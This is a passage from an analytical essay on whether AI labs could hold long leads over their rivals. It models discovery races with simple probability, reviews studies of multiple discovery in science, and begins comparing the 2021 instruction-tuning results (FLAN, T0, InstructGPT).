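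The base rate is also uncertain. AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends and found ten with a clear jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Its researchers had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the proportion can't be applied to technologies in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to correct for this and estimated 24 per cent. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent. He knew of nothing in AI comparable to new physics, and a jump close to the human level is a narrower prediction than a jump at any point in a technology's history. He also said that researchers had been working on AI for 60 years and might already have made the easy gains. That last reason is the crowded-field argument itself, so his estimate is not independent evidence for the argument.

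The probabilities were closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. Bensinger said he wouldn't be confused by somebody who gave Yudkowsky's kind of world a 25 per cent chance, but he couldn't follow how anyone got down to 5 per cent from the efficiency of the field alone.

### Naming the measure and the rivals in advance

While trying to agree on a bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a partial answer to the boundary problem. Yudkowsky imagined 100 start-ups that had together spent $10 billion looking for ideas. One of them found a method ten times more efficient after spending only $100 million. Christiano counted that as a small amount of work because he compared it with all the work that had gone into the problem, including work on other approaches. This draws the boundary around the problem rather than the winning method. A new design for translation software competes with every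 other way of translating, so nobody can say afterwards that it had no competitors.

They tested this on machine translation. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and that this limit would fall as AI grew. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, had far exceeded that limit. By Christiano's reading of the paper's figures, the new design was worth about 100 times as much computing power for English to German, and about ten times for English to French. He was surprised and accepted this as evidence against his view, though he thought gains that large were becoming rarer. He said it would also count significantly against his view if, within the next year, DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten in computing power on translation.

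A useful forecast has to name the task and how it will be scored before anyone knows the result. It should list every group with a score, whatever its method, and roughly what each has spent. It should compare the new system with the best rival of the same date, since any new system looks good next to a year-old rival. It should also state how large a gain would count as a jump, and whether the forecast is about the cost of training a system or of running it.

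With these details fixed, even the Wright Flyer is a clear case. A 1902 forecast of the cost of carrying a passenger 100 miles would easily have held up after the Flyer flew. But if the forecast had been about keeping a powered machine and its pilot in the air, with Langley and the Wrights both listed as competitors, the flight would have counted as a jump by the Wrights, who had less money than Langley.

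A list of tasks can still miss the surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. He thought the decisive technology might do only a little better on the tasks people already measured, but improve much faster on some task few had tried. Christiano predicted he and Yudkowsky would then argue about whether the new task was worth anything.

A second condition, based on money, would cover most such cases. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if a project picked out for its success was worth ten times what it cost, but he called it crazy for somebody to spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year. The condition could set a limit between those two, and any AI product from any company that exceeded it would count against his view. This would miss a system that acted before its owners had sold anything, which is the case Yudkowsky feared most.

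## What a simple race model says about leads

Suppose several labs are looking for the same advance and can't copy each other. A simple model gives how long the first lab to find it can expect to be the only one that has it. Figures below without a named source are illustrations of the argument, not estimates for real labs.

The model has N labs looking for the same advance. Each has the same chance of finding it in any given week, however long it has been looking, and learns nothing from the others. A lab that would need two years on average finds the advance at a rate, λ, of 0.5 per year. The labs' rates add, so six such labs have a combined rate of 3 per year, and the average wait until the first of them succeeds is 1/(Nλ), or four months.

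The other N − 1 labs are then still looking. Past searching counts for nothing in this model, so they are in the same position as labs that start that day, and the next success takes another 1/((N − 1)λ) on average. This is the average lead. It lasts longer than T years only if none of the remaining labs succeeds in that time, which has a probability of exp(−(N − 1)λT), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. With λ at 0.5:

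| Labs | Average wait for the first finder | Average lead over the second | Chance of a lead over a year | Average lead divided by average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 61% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 37% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 8% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 1% | 1.1 |

Going from two labs to six cuts the first lab's average lead over the second by four-fifths, even if no lab copies another. This supports Christiano's view of crowded fields. But the last of the six labs still finds the advance about four and a half years after the first.

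Economists have used models like this since the 1970s to study races for patents. *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) describes an early one by Glenn Loury, in which firms compete for a reward that only the first to introduce an innovation will get. Such a race ends with the first discovery, so the runner-up's delay doesn't matter, although it matters a great deal for AI.

### Many advances, one long lead

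With six labs, any one advance has about an 8 per cent chance of giving a lab a lead longer than a year. Over 20 independent advances, the chance of at least one such lead rises to about 82 per cent, and the longest of the 20 leads averages about 17 months. So the strictest version of the crowded-field conclusion, that no lab ever holds an advance alone for a year, would probably be false even if six equal labs always pursued the same advances.

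This result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody knows beforehand which lab will get the long lead or on which advance. Any particular lab has only about a 24 per cent chance of getting one. The model also treats all advances as equally large, though they differ in size. If only one of the 20 is important enough to be dangerous, the chance of a long lead on that one is still 8 per cent.

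### Months or advances

Having more labs shortens leads partly because advances arrive sooner. If labs work on one advance after another, the average wait for an advance is also the usual time between advances. With N labs, the average lead is N/(N − 1) times this wait, which is 2 waits for two labs and 1.2 for six, and it never falls below 1. The chance of a lead longer than three average waits falls from 22 per cent with two labs to 8 per cent with six, but it would still be about 5 per cent with a thousand labs.

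A government that needs a year to pass a law will care about the lead in months, while a rival that fears being overpowered will care more about how many advances it is behind. Adding labs beyond the first few barely changes the lead measured in advances.

However, this assumes that past work doesn't bring a lab any closer to the advance. Suppose instead that the advance takes four steps, each averaging six months. A lab still needs two years on average, but when the first lab finishes, a rival may already be on its last step. The average lead between two labs falls from 24 months to about 13. Among six labs, the average lead stays at about 4.8 months, but it is now less than half the average wait for the first success, which rises from four months to about 11 because a lab can no longer succeed with a single lucky guess.

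If progress takes a lot of work, as Christiano thought, more competition narrows the gaps between labs, even relative to the field's pace. But if progress depends on one missing insight, as Yudkowsky feared, more competition mostly makes everything happen sooner.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that when past research has no effect on a firm's chances, "no firm can ever pull ahead" before the discovery. Once firms can pull ahead, they may respond to each other's progress. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reviews models of races with several stages. If each stage takes a predictable amount of work, a firm that falls even slightly behind drops out at once. If luck affects how long a stage takes, the follower keeps going but spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. Leads would then be longer than the simple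 model predicts.

Doraszelski thought real firms that fall behind often try to catch up instead of giving up. When the start-up Transmeta unveiled a chip that used very little power in 2000, Intel promised to match it the following year. In his own model, a firm's chance of success depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. His model seems closer to AI, where the second lab to reach a capability can still sell it and has less reason to give up than the loser of a patent race.

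### When labs try different approaches

The model so far assumes that every lab tries the approach that works. Suppose instead that each of six labs has an independent 10 per cent chance of trying it. About half the time, no lab does. In 76 per cent of the cases where at least one lab tries it, only one does. If each lab's chance is 50 per cent, that figure falls to about 10 per cent. With each lab's chance still at 10 per cent, it would take about 35 labs to bring the figure that low.

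How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how much the labs' work overlaps. Suppose λ is 0.5 for every lab on the right approach, and the others never switch to it. If all six labs try it, a lead lasts more than a year 8 per cent of the time. Among cases in which at least one lab tries it, the figure rises to about 42 per cent when each lab has a 50 per cent chance of trying it, and to about 90 per cent when each has a 10 per cent chance. The last two figures are too high for real labs, which do switch once they hear that something works, but they show that we cannot estimate leads well from the number of labs without knowing what each is working on.

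Labs also choose approaches partly based on what their rivals are doing. *Research Joint Ventures (2022)* models two identical firms that choose among research projects of different costs. Both fund the cheapest projects and neither funds the most expensive. Only one firm funds each project in between, although the other has the same abilities, because a project can be worth paying for only if nobody else is doing it.

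This fits the claim that competitors use up the cheap improvements, since both firms fund those projects. But it also means that only one firm will fund some of the costlier projects, even when both act sensibly. If one of those projects turns out to matter most, the firm that funded it could have a long lead.

### Bunched discoveries and shared blind spots

Labs buy the same chips and read the same papers, so their discoveries aren't independent. Suppose an advance is impossible until a better chip arrives, which takes ten years on average, and that each of six labs then finds it at a rate of 2 per year. The average lead is about five weeks. If we knew only that each lab took about ten and a half years on average, and treated the labs as independent, we would predict a lead of about 25 months.

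A shared prerequisite can therefore make discoveries arrive close together even when few labs are competing. In this example, the average lead would be six months even with only two labs. When two labs announce the same result within a few months of each other, the reason may simply be that both were waiting for the same chip.

The same influences can also make labs overlook the same things. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the success of training ever larger models had led everyone to do the same thing. He thought there were now more companies than ideas.

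Herding makes average overlap misleading. Suppose half of the useful approaches are fashionable and each of six labs has a 90 per cent chance of trying each one, while the other half are unfashionable and the chance is 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, as before. But nobody tries 27 per cent of the approaches, compared with under 2 per cent if every approach had an even chance. Of the approaches that anyone tries, 24 per cent have only one lab working on them, compared with 10 per cent in the even case. Almost all of these are unfashionable, so an observer who studied only the fashionable approaches would see close races everywhere and conclude that long leads were impossible.

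People disagree about whether today's labs share a blind spot of this kind. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict how the world changes, because he thinks large language models are a dead end. If he is wrong, the companies that train language models have a good reason to agree with each other, but if he is right, their number is a poor guide to how many companies could quickly match a successful world model.

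Labs can also give up together. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure (2016)* models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a problem can be solved, and become more pessimistic the longer they fail. In one example with expensive research, the two firms together search about 15 per cent less before quitting than a single firm would, but they search slightly more when research is much cheaper. In the expensive case, a firm that finds a solution early reveals it, but one that finds it later keeps it secret, so its rival may abandon a problem the firm has already solved.

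### Unequal labs

Leads are shortest on average when the labs are equal. If one lab has a rate of 1.5 per year and five others have 0.3 each, the combined rate is still 3, so advances arrive as often as before. But the large lab now finds half of them first, and its lead when it does averages eight months, compared with 4.4 months when a small lab is first.

The large lab also gets most of the long leads. Over 20 advances, it has about a 91 per cent chance of at least one lead of more than a year, compared with 24 per cent for any particular lab when all six are equal. If it can use one lead to get the next, the advances are not independent, and the 91 per cent figure understates its advantage.

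*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) treats the classic patent race, under certain conditions, as a contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A lab would then have to spend five times as much to be five times as fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so the lab would need 25 times as much computing power. In Gan's example, a lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The delay is only about four months partly because the lab's total computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

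Gan chose these values for illustration, but the general point seems right. If returns to spending diminish quickly, a lab with much less money can stay fairly close. Diminishing returns don't help the poorer lab if an idea works only above a certain scale.

### What happens to each lab's rate

In the table, λ stays fixed as labs join, but new labs can change how fast the others work. *Bridging Distant Ideas (2026)* assumes that each firm's own rate of discovery falls as more firms search, although the total still rises. If each lab's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labs, going from two labs to six would lower it from 0.5 to 0.29. The average lead among the six would then be 8.3 months, compared with 4.8 months if the rate had stayed at 0.5.

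Competition can also make each lab try harder. Gan finds that labs race faster when there are more of them, provided that the extra labs don't add to the total danger of a catastrophe. If they do, each lab may put less into research. In *Distributional Competition (2026)*, firms choose how risky their research is as well as how fast, and discoveries tend to come earlier than they would if one planner ran all the firms. But earlier discoveries aren't necessarily closer together, since a race in which every firm chooses risky research could produce an early winner with a long lead.

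*Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models a race between two firms in which speed is purely a choice, with no element of luck. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it can get ahead only by going faster than its rival for a while. If two tied firms both pause, the lead stays at zero because neither is advancing, rather than because of competition.

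The crowded-field argument is also in some tension with itself, because its claim that the remaining gains are hard doesn't support its claim that labs make discoveries simultaneously. If labs have used up the easy gains and what remains takes much more work, λ should fall. With six labs, a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the average lead from 4.8 months to two years. Each remaining advance may be smaller, so a long lead on it would matter less. But labs would have to spend more, or more labs would have to join, to keep leads as short as they were.

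### Simonton's model of multiples

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled how many people make the same discovery, not how much time separates them. A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently, and a *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or group makes. Simonton used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many separate chances to happen, each with a low probability.

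Let μ be the average number of finders per possible discovery. The chance that nobody finds it is e^−μ, and the chance that exactly one person does is μe^−μ. Discoveries that nobody made leave no record, so the share of recorded discoveries made at least twice is (1 − e^−μ − μe^−μ)/(1 − e^−μ). The formula gives 2.5 per cent when μ is 0.05, 42 per cent when μ is 1 and 84 per cent when μ is 3. Even when μ is 3, about one recorded discovery in six would have only one finder.

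Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that the Poisson distribution fits the historical lists of multiples (discoveries made independently more than once) very well, and that more than a third of possible discoveries would have had no finder. That puts μ, the mean number of finders per possible discovery, at about 1. At that level, a possible discovery is more likely to have no finder than to have two or more, so luck could play a large part. Earlier writers had instead treated multiples as proof that discoveries are inevitable once the time is ripe.

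But nobody can count the discoveries that were never made. Simonton ran six simulations, some of which let people hear about each other's successes and failures or made some discoveries easier than others. All six produced the same pattern of doubles, triples and so on, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made. So we can't tell from a good fit to the lists which process produced them, or how many good ideas everyone missed.

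Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute that multiples fit a Poisson distribution. They examined four collections of multiples, including Simonton's, and found more discoveries with many finders than that distribution would give. They conclude that multiples are not independent. Herding would produce this pattern, since popular problems would get many finders and neglected ones few or none. An average μ for the whole of science would then be a poor guide to any one problem in AI.

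Simonton's formula also leaves out time. Suppose a lab publishes a discovery after a delay, and its rivals then stop looking for it. With six labs and λ at 0.5, a second lab makes the discovery independently 71 per cent of the time if the delay is six months, but only 19 per cent if it is one month. A low rate of multiples can therefore result from quick publication, even when many labs could have made the discovery. Importance also seems to matter. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas already known to be big and less common for the rest.

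## How often the same discovery is made twice in science

In the race model, a lead can last weeks or years, depending on how many groups are looking for the same advance and how fast each one works. The history of science gives some idea of realistic numbers, because scientists also compete to be first and have often made the same discovery independently. If such repeated discoveries are common, a lab that finds something important should expect another lab to find it soon.

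### Lists of multiples

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell filed a few hours earlier, according to Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), and the legal dispute lasted until 1879. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

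The sociologist Robert Merton, who made the idea of multiple discovery famous, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had made a stronger claim in 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, when only one scientist is credited with a discovery, it is often because others who were heading for the same result stopped once the first published.

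Unpublished discoveries are a good test of Merton's claim that somebody else would have made the same discovery, since they can't discourage others from working on the problem. The eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish left many results in his notebooks that other people later rediscovered. He worked out the law of force between electric charges about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, and something close to Ohm's law more than 40 years before Georg Ohm. This supports Merton's claim, but a rival who takes 12 or 40 years to make the same discovery does little to limit a lead.

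A list of cases, however long, doesn't show what share of discoveries are multiples. The 148 multiples could come from 200 discoveries or from two million, and people who compile such lists look specifically for multiples. Merton's claim is also hard to test, because if every singleton counts as a multiple that never got the chance to happen, no number of singletons can count against it.

Lists of repeated discoveries also depend on how loosely someone describes each discovery. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the management researcher Michaël Bikard writes that critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about which discoveries counted as the same. For example, Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all made lamps that glowed when a current heated them. But Edison's filament had a high electrical resistance, so a power station could supply many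 lamps through thin wires, while Swan's early lamps needed thick and expensive copper. Perhaps only Edison invented a lamp that could light a city, so a rival who has only the broad idea has not caught up.

### Studies with a denominator

To estimate how often the same discovery is made twice, researchers need a record that also includes discoveries only one team made. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, gathered five studies that come close to having such a record.

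| Field | What counts as a multiple | Number found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, surveyed in 1966 | A scientist reports that a rival has already published the result of a current project | 1.2% of 1,947 scientists | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish the same or a very similar protein before either result is public | 1,611 races among 67,297 projects | 2.9% chance of losing a race |
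| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the same technical term in the same year | 197 of 3,488 terms | 5.6% of terms |
| Biomedical papers | Later authors repeatedly cite two papers together, as if for one discovery | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers | Under 0.1% of papers |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office decides a dispute over who invented something first | 1,329 decisions against 6.3 million patents | About 0.02% of patents |

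The sociologist Warren Hagstrom carried out the 1966 survey. Clancy assumes that the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, so he doubles 1.2 per cent to get a risk of about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. In the same survey, 63 per cent said that a rival had beaten them at least once in their career. That is consistent with a low risk per project, because a scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

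The protein figures are the most reliable, because structural biologists keep nearly complete records. Journals require anyone who works out a protein's three-dimensional shape to deposit it in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps the result confidential until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore find teams that had finished the same protein without seeing each other's work. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier, and its result came out two months earlier.

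The 2.9 per cent is the chance that a team loses such a race. Counting winners as well, just under 5 per cent of projects were in one. That figure still leaves out many rivals, because Hill and Stein dropped near-ties and counted only losers who had finished before the winner's result came out. When they looked for teams that had done the main experiment but hadn't yet deposited a structure, they found 1,778, compared with 979 late-stage losers for whom they had the same data. Including these earlier-stage teams would nearly triple the number of losers, and would still miss teams that gave up at that point, because the archive has no record of them.

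These races also give some idea of how long leads last. Losers who had already finished released their results about four months after the winner, though the archive publishes everything within a year, which limits that figure. Those who were still working took more than two years on average. That average reflects more than their speed, because many expanded their projects after seeing the winner's paper, and some used the winner's structure as a template for their own. Even in a field with records this good, it is hard to tell independent discovery from copying after the first publication.

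Painter and colleagues produced the evolutionary medicine figure by counting technical terms new to the field that later papers reused. The figure is probably too high, because one author can introduce a term in two papers in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible.

Bikard found the pairs with a computer search for papers that other scientists cite side by side in the same brackets. Each paper needs at least five citations, and the search needs the full text of at least three papers that cite the two together. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met these conditions. If one in ten could, fewer than 1 per cent of those belong to a pair, but if only one in 100 could, the figure may be as high as 7 per cent. Clancy thinks the data suggest a rate well below 3 per cent, but they are too uncertain to show that. The search also misses races in which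 the winner got nearly all the citations.

The rate for patents is less than a hundredth of the rates for proteins and for Hagstrom's scientists. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office had to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli and colleagues collected these decisions. Much of the gap is probably because the rewards differ. Only one party can win a patent, so an inventor who finds a rival's patent has little reason to apply. The second team to solve a protein's structure still gets about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, so it usually finishes and publishes.

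Clancy also used rejected patent applications to estimate roughly that later inventors repeat at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over ten years. That figure would include people who read about an invention and tried to patent a variation on it. The studies measure different things, but none of them suggests that another team is typically close to making the same discovery.

### Searching tens of millions of papers

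Two groups published much larger searches in February 2025, and they disagree about how to recognise a multiple. Li and colleagues look for papers that replace an older one, meaning that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. They count two papers that replace the same older paper as one multiple discovery. Their examples include Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who independently showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs usually come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

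However, two papers can replace the same older paper without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues support their method by showing that a paper and the one it replaces share a field 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance, but papers in the same field can report different results. Another of their examples is the structure of DNA, where they count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick. This is a poor example of independence because Watson and Crick had seen unpublished data from Franklin's work.

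Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, criticise the measure that Li and colleagues use. If one of two twin papers cites the other even once, its score can fall from the highest possible value to the lowest, which hides the cases a search is meant to find. Their method uses the whole citation network to position each paper according to the later work it leads to, and treats papers in nearly the same position as possible twins.

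Kim and colleagues applied this method to more than 55 million papers. The ten papers with the largest gap between the two measures were all related to well-known simultaneous discoveries. But they call a discovery simultaneous if separate teams reached the same conclusion or if one team published a single study as two papers. Because the second case involves only one team, counts of similar papers can overstate how often scientists make the same discovery independently.

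### Important targets draw more competitors

The average rate of duplicate discovery across all of science may be a poor guide to the rate for the most important discoveries. If more people look for important discoveries, more than one of them should find the same thing more often. Hill and Stein found that protein structures that teams raced to solve received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other structures.

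A weakness of that comparison is that a paper may collect more citations after the discovery simply because several teams work on its subject. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) therefore predicted each structure's citations from facts available beforehand, such as whether the protein was human and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins with the highest predicted citations were in races more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 6 per cent for those with the lowest.

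Visible promise therefore nearly doubled the chance of a race, but almost nine in ten of the most promising proteins still had no second team close to finishing. The true effect is probably larger, since the predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, and a specialist would know much more about which proteins were worth solving. The figures also leave out rivals at an earlier stage.

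Some targets are far more crowded than that. Clancy reports that the most contested group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, though some of these may have been follow-up work, not attempts to be first. Covid-19 vaccines, whose value was obvious before any existed, are a clearer case. Bikard counted more than 150 teams trying to develop one in 2020, and US regulators authorised the first two a week apart that December.

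Competition also makes teams hurry a little. Scientists finished the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the results were less accurate. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups with little interest in being first, which suggests that racing was at least part of the cause.

Researchers overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just completed a very promising project and to guess the chance that someone else would publish first. The average guess was 27 per cent. The real figure was 2.9 per cent for all projects and about 8 per cent for projects chosen to resemble the imagined one. A lab's fear that its competitors are about to overtake it is therefore weak evidence that they are.

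### From a yearly risk to a long wait

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would stay unfound if its discoverer had dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea in any given year is p, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − p)^20. That is 54 per cent when p is 3 per cent, and 67 per cent when p is 2 per cent. So if a typical scientist abandons a typical idea, it will more likely than not still be unpublished 20 years later. If the 2 to 3 per cent risk applies to a two-year project instead of a single year, the chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

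Clancy supposes that p might be 10 per cent for an important idea, which lowers the chance that the idea stays undiscovered to 12 per cent. The 10 per cent figure was not measured, but it is close to the share of the most promising proteins that were in races.

The calculation uses a constant yearly chance of discovery, but the real chance may rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they lose interest in the subject. The chance also differs between ideas, which can change the result substantially. Suppose one idea in ten has a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, while the other nine each have a 0.5 per cent chance. The average is about 2.5 per cent. If every idea had that average chance, around 61 per cent would still be unfound after 20 years. In the mixed case, about 82 per cent are still unfound, although the popular idea has only about a 1 per cent chance of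 remaining so.

The crowded-field argument also requires a much higher rate of discovery than Merton's claim does. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, someone will probably find it within two decades, so Merton could fairly call its discovery close to inevitable. But at that rate, it takes between six and seven years for the chance of a second finder to reach one half. In the race model with six labs, each of which needs two years on average, the other five have a 92 per cent chance of producing a second finder within a year. Short leads depend on rates like that, and none of these studies found an average close to it.

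### When scientists could not read each other's work

A better test would be to stop news of discoveries from spreading and see how many of them other scientists made independently. The First World War came close to creating these conditions. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent.

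They then compared English translations of paper titles from the two sides. The titles became less alike with each year of the war. When journals began to cross borders again, the gap stopped widening but did not close. Contact seems to have helped keep the two sides working on the same problems. If anyone with the right training would make the same discoveries, their work should have stayed similar without it.

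Titles show what scientists were studying, not what they found, and each side may have turned to different war work. Even so, the result complicates the case for expecting short leads among secretive labs. Over several years, secrecy may make other people less likely to be working on the same problems, even though it can't stop them from having the same idea.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran, economists who studied the collapse of the Soviet Union, describe whole areas of mathematics in which one side was much stronger than the other. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened new areas of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years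 and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He got help from a Soviet colleague, whose countrymen had already done a lot of work on such problems.

Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently identified a family of computing problems so closely related that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973. Computer scientists still regard this as a central idea in their field.

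After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more, but the number of papers they wrote and the citations those papers received changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have reached the West, or that Western mathematicians may have found them independently. To tell which is right, he proposes looking for a Western equivalent of each of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West. If most had one, that would be good evidence that important ideas have more than one discoverer even when nobody can copy.

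### Importance seen beforehand and afterwards

Clancy concludes that if people can see in advance that an idea will be important, others are probably close to finding it too. Ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect are much less likely to be found, because few people look for them. If one of those people gives up, it may be a long time before anybody else tries.

Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance shows how a discovery made by one person can later be made by several. Mendel published his experiments with peas in 1866, but hardly anyone saw why they mattered, and nobody repeated the discovery for 34 years. By 1900 heredity had become a major question in biology, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published the same pattern within weeks of each other. Historians disagree about how much each owed to Mendel's paper.

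Yudkowsky's secrets are ideas of the second kind. Christiano mostly had the first kind in mind, since he expected people to crowd into anything obviously valuable. But rivals' work overlaps only if they can also see that a particular route to the goal is promising.

In structural biology, each protein is a separate, well-defined target, and scientists solve 91 per cent of them with the same technique, so two teams that choose the same protein will usually do much the same work. An AI lab has many more ways to try to build a better model, so its rivals may not think a particular idea is worth testing until it has worked.

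## Instruction tuning and reasoning models: found together or copied?

On at least two occasions, several AI labs have produced similar results within a few months of each other. In 2021, several groups trained language models to follow written instructions. Between September 2024 and January 2025, five labs announced models that work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the researchers described their work as concurrent or independent. If they were right, these are good examples of rivals making the same discovery at about the same time, but if the later labs were following the first, the examples support only the claim that a lab loses its lead when rivals copy its work.

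### Three tests

Two results count as a true multiple, of the kind that keeps leads short, only if they pass three tests:

1. The groups had the same idea. Having the same goal isn't enough. Their methods should be so alike that either group could have used the other's.
2. Neither group knew of the other's work. Knowing that a rival has succeeded counts as knowledge, even if the rival hasn't said how.
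3. They made the discovery at about the same time. What matters is when the method first worked inside each lab, which can be long before anyone announced it.

Labs rarely publish the experiment logs that would show when each lab developed these methods, so most of the evidence is indirect. It includes what the papers cite, how much work they required, and what rival labs said about each other.

### Teaching a text predictor to follow requests

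GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. Such a model continues a text in a likely way, which may not be what the user wants. If someone types "Write a poem about the sea", it may add more homework exercises instead of a poem, because sentences like that often appear in lists of exercises. Users worked around this by wording requests carefully or by putting a few solved examples before the request.

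Instruction tuning is a short period of further training on requests paired with good answers. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the good answers more likely. The important finding was that training on enough kinds of request also improves the model's answers to new kinds.

An early version of instruction tuning came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected instructions that researchers had already written for the paid workers who built their datasets. The collection, called Natural Instructions, had 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. In one experiment they trained a small model on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. Models that saw the instructions did 19 per cent better on unseen tasks than models that did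 not. Adding more training tasks helped only the models that saw the instructions.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google used a model about 1,000 times larger. They took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a film review labelled "positive" became a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. To make sure each test task was new to the model, they left all datasets of that type out of its training. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given solved examples in the prompt.

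T0 followed six weeks later from BigScience, an open collaboration organised around the company Hugging Face. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) also rewrote public datasets as written requests. T0 was about 16 times smaller than GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets, all for types of task T0 hadn't been trained on.

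OpenAI's InstructGPT used a different kind of data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the model learned to imitate those answers. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a second model learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the first model more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

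| Name | First public | Parameters | Training material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 0.14 billion | Instructions written for paid workers | 19% better on new tasks with instructions than without |
| FLAN | September 2021 | 137 billion | Public datasets rewritten as requests | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets |
| T0 | October 2021 | 11 billion | Public datasets rewritten as requests | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
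| InstructGPT | January 2021 (early version), March 2022 (paper) | 1.3 to 175 billion | Answers written by people, then rankings | Smallest version preferred to GPT-3 |

### FLAN and T0 come close to a true multiple

Google and BigScience almost certainly had the same idea. Webson and colleagues wrote that Google's FLAN uses "largely the same method". Both teams used 62 datasets in 12 groups, though the lists differ. They were drawing on the same stock of public datasets, so the matching numbers don't necessarily mean that one team copied the other.

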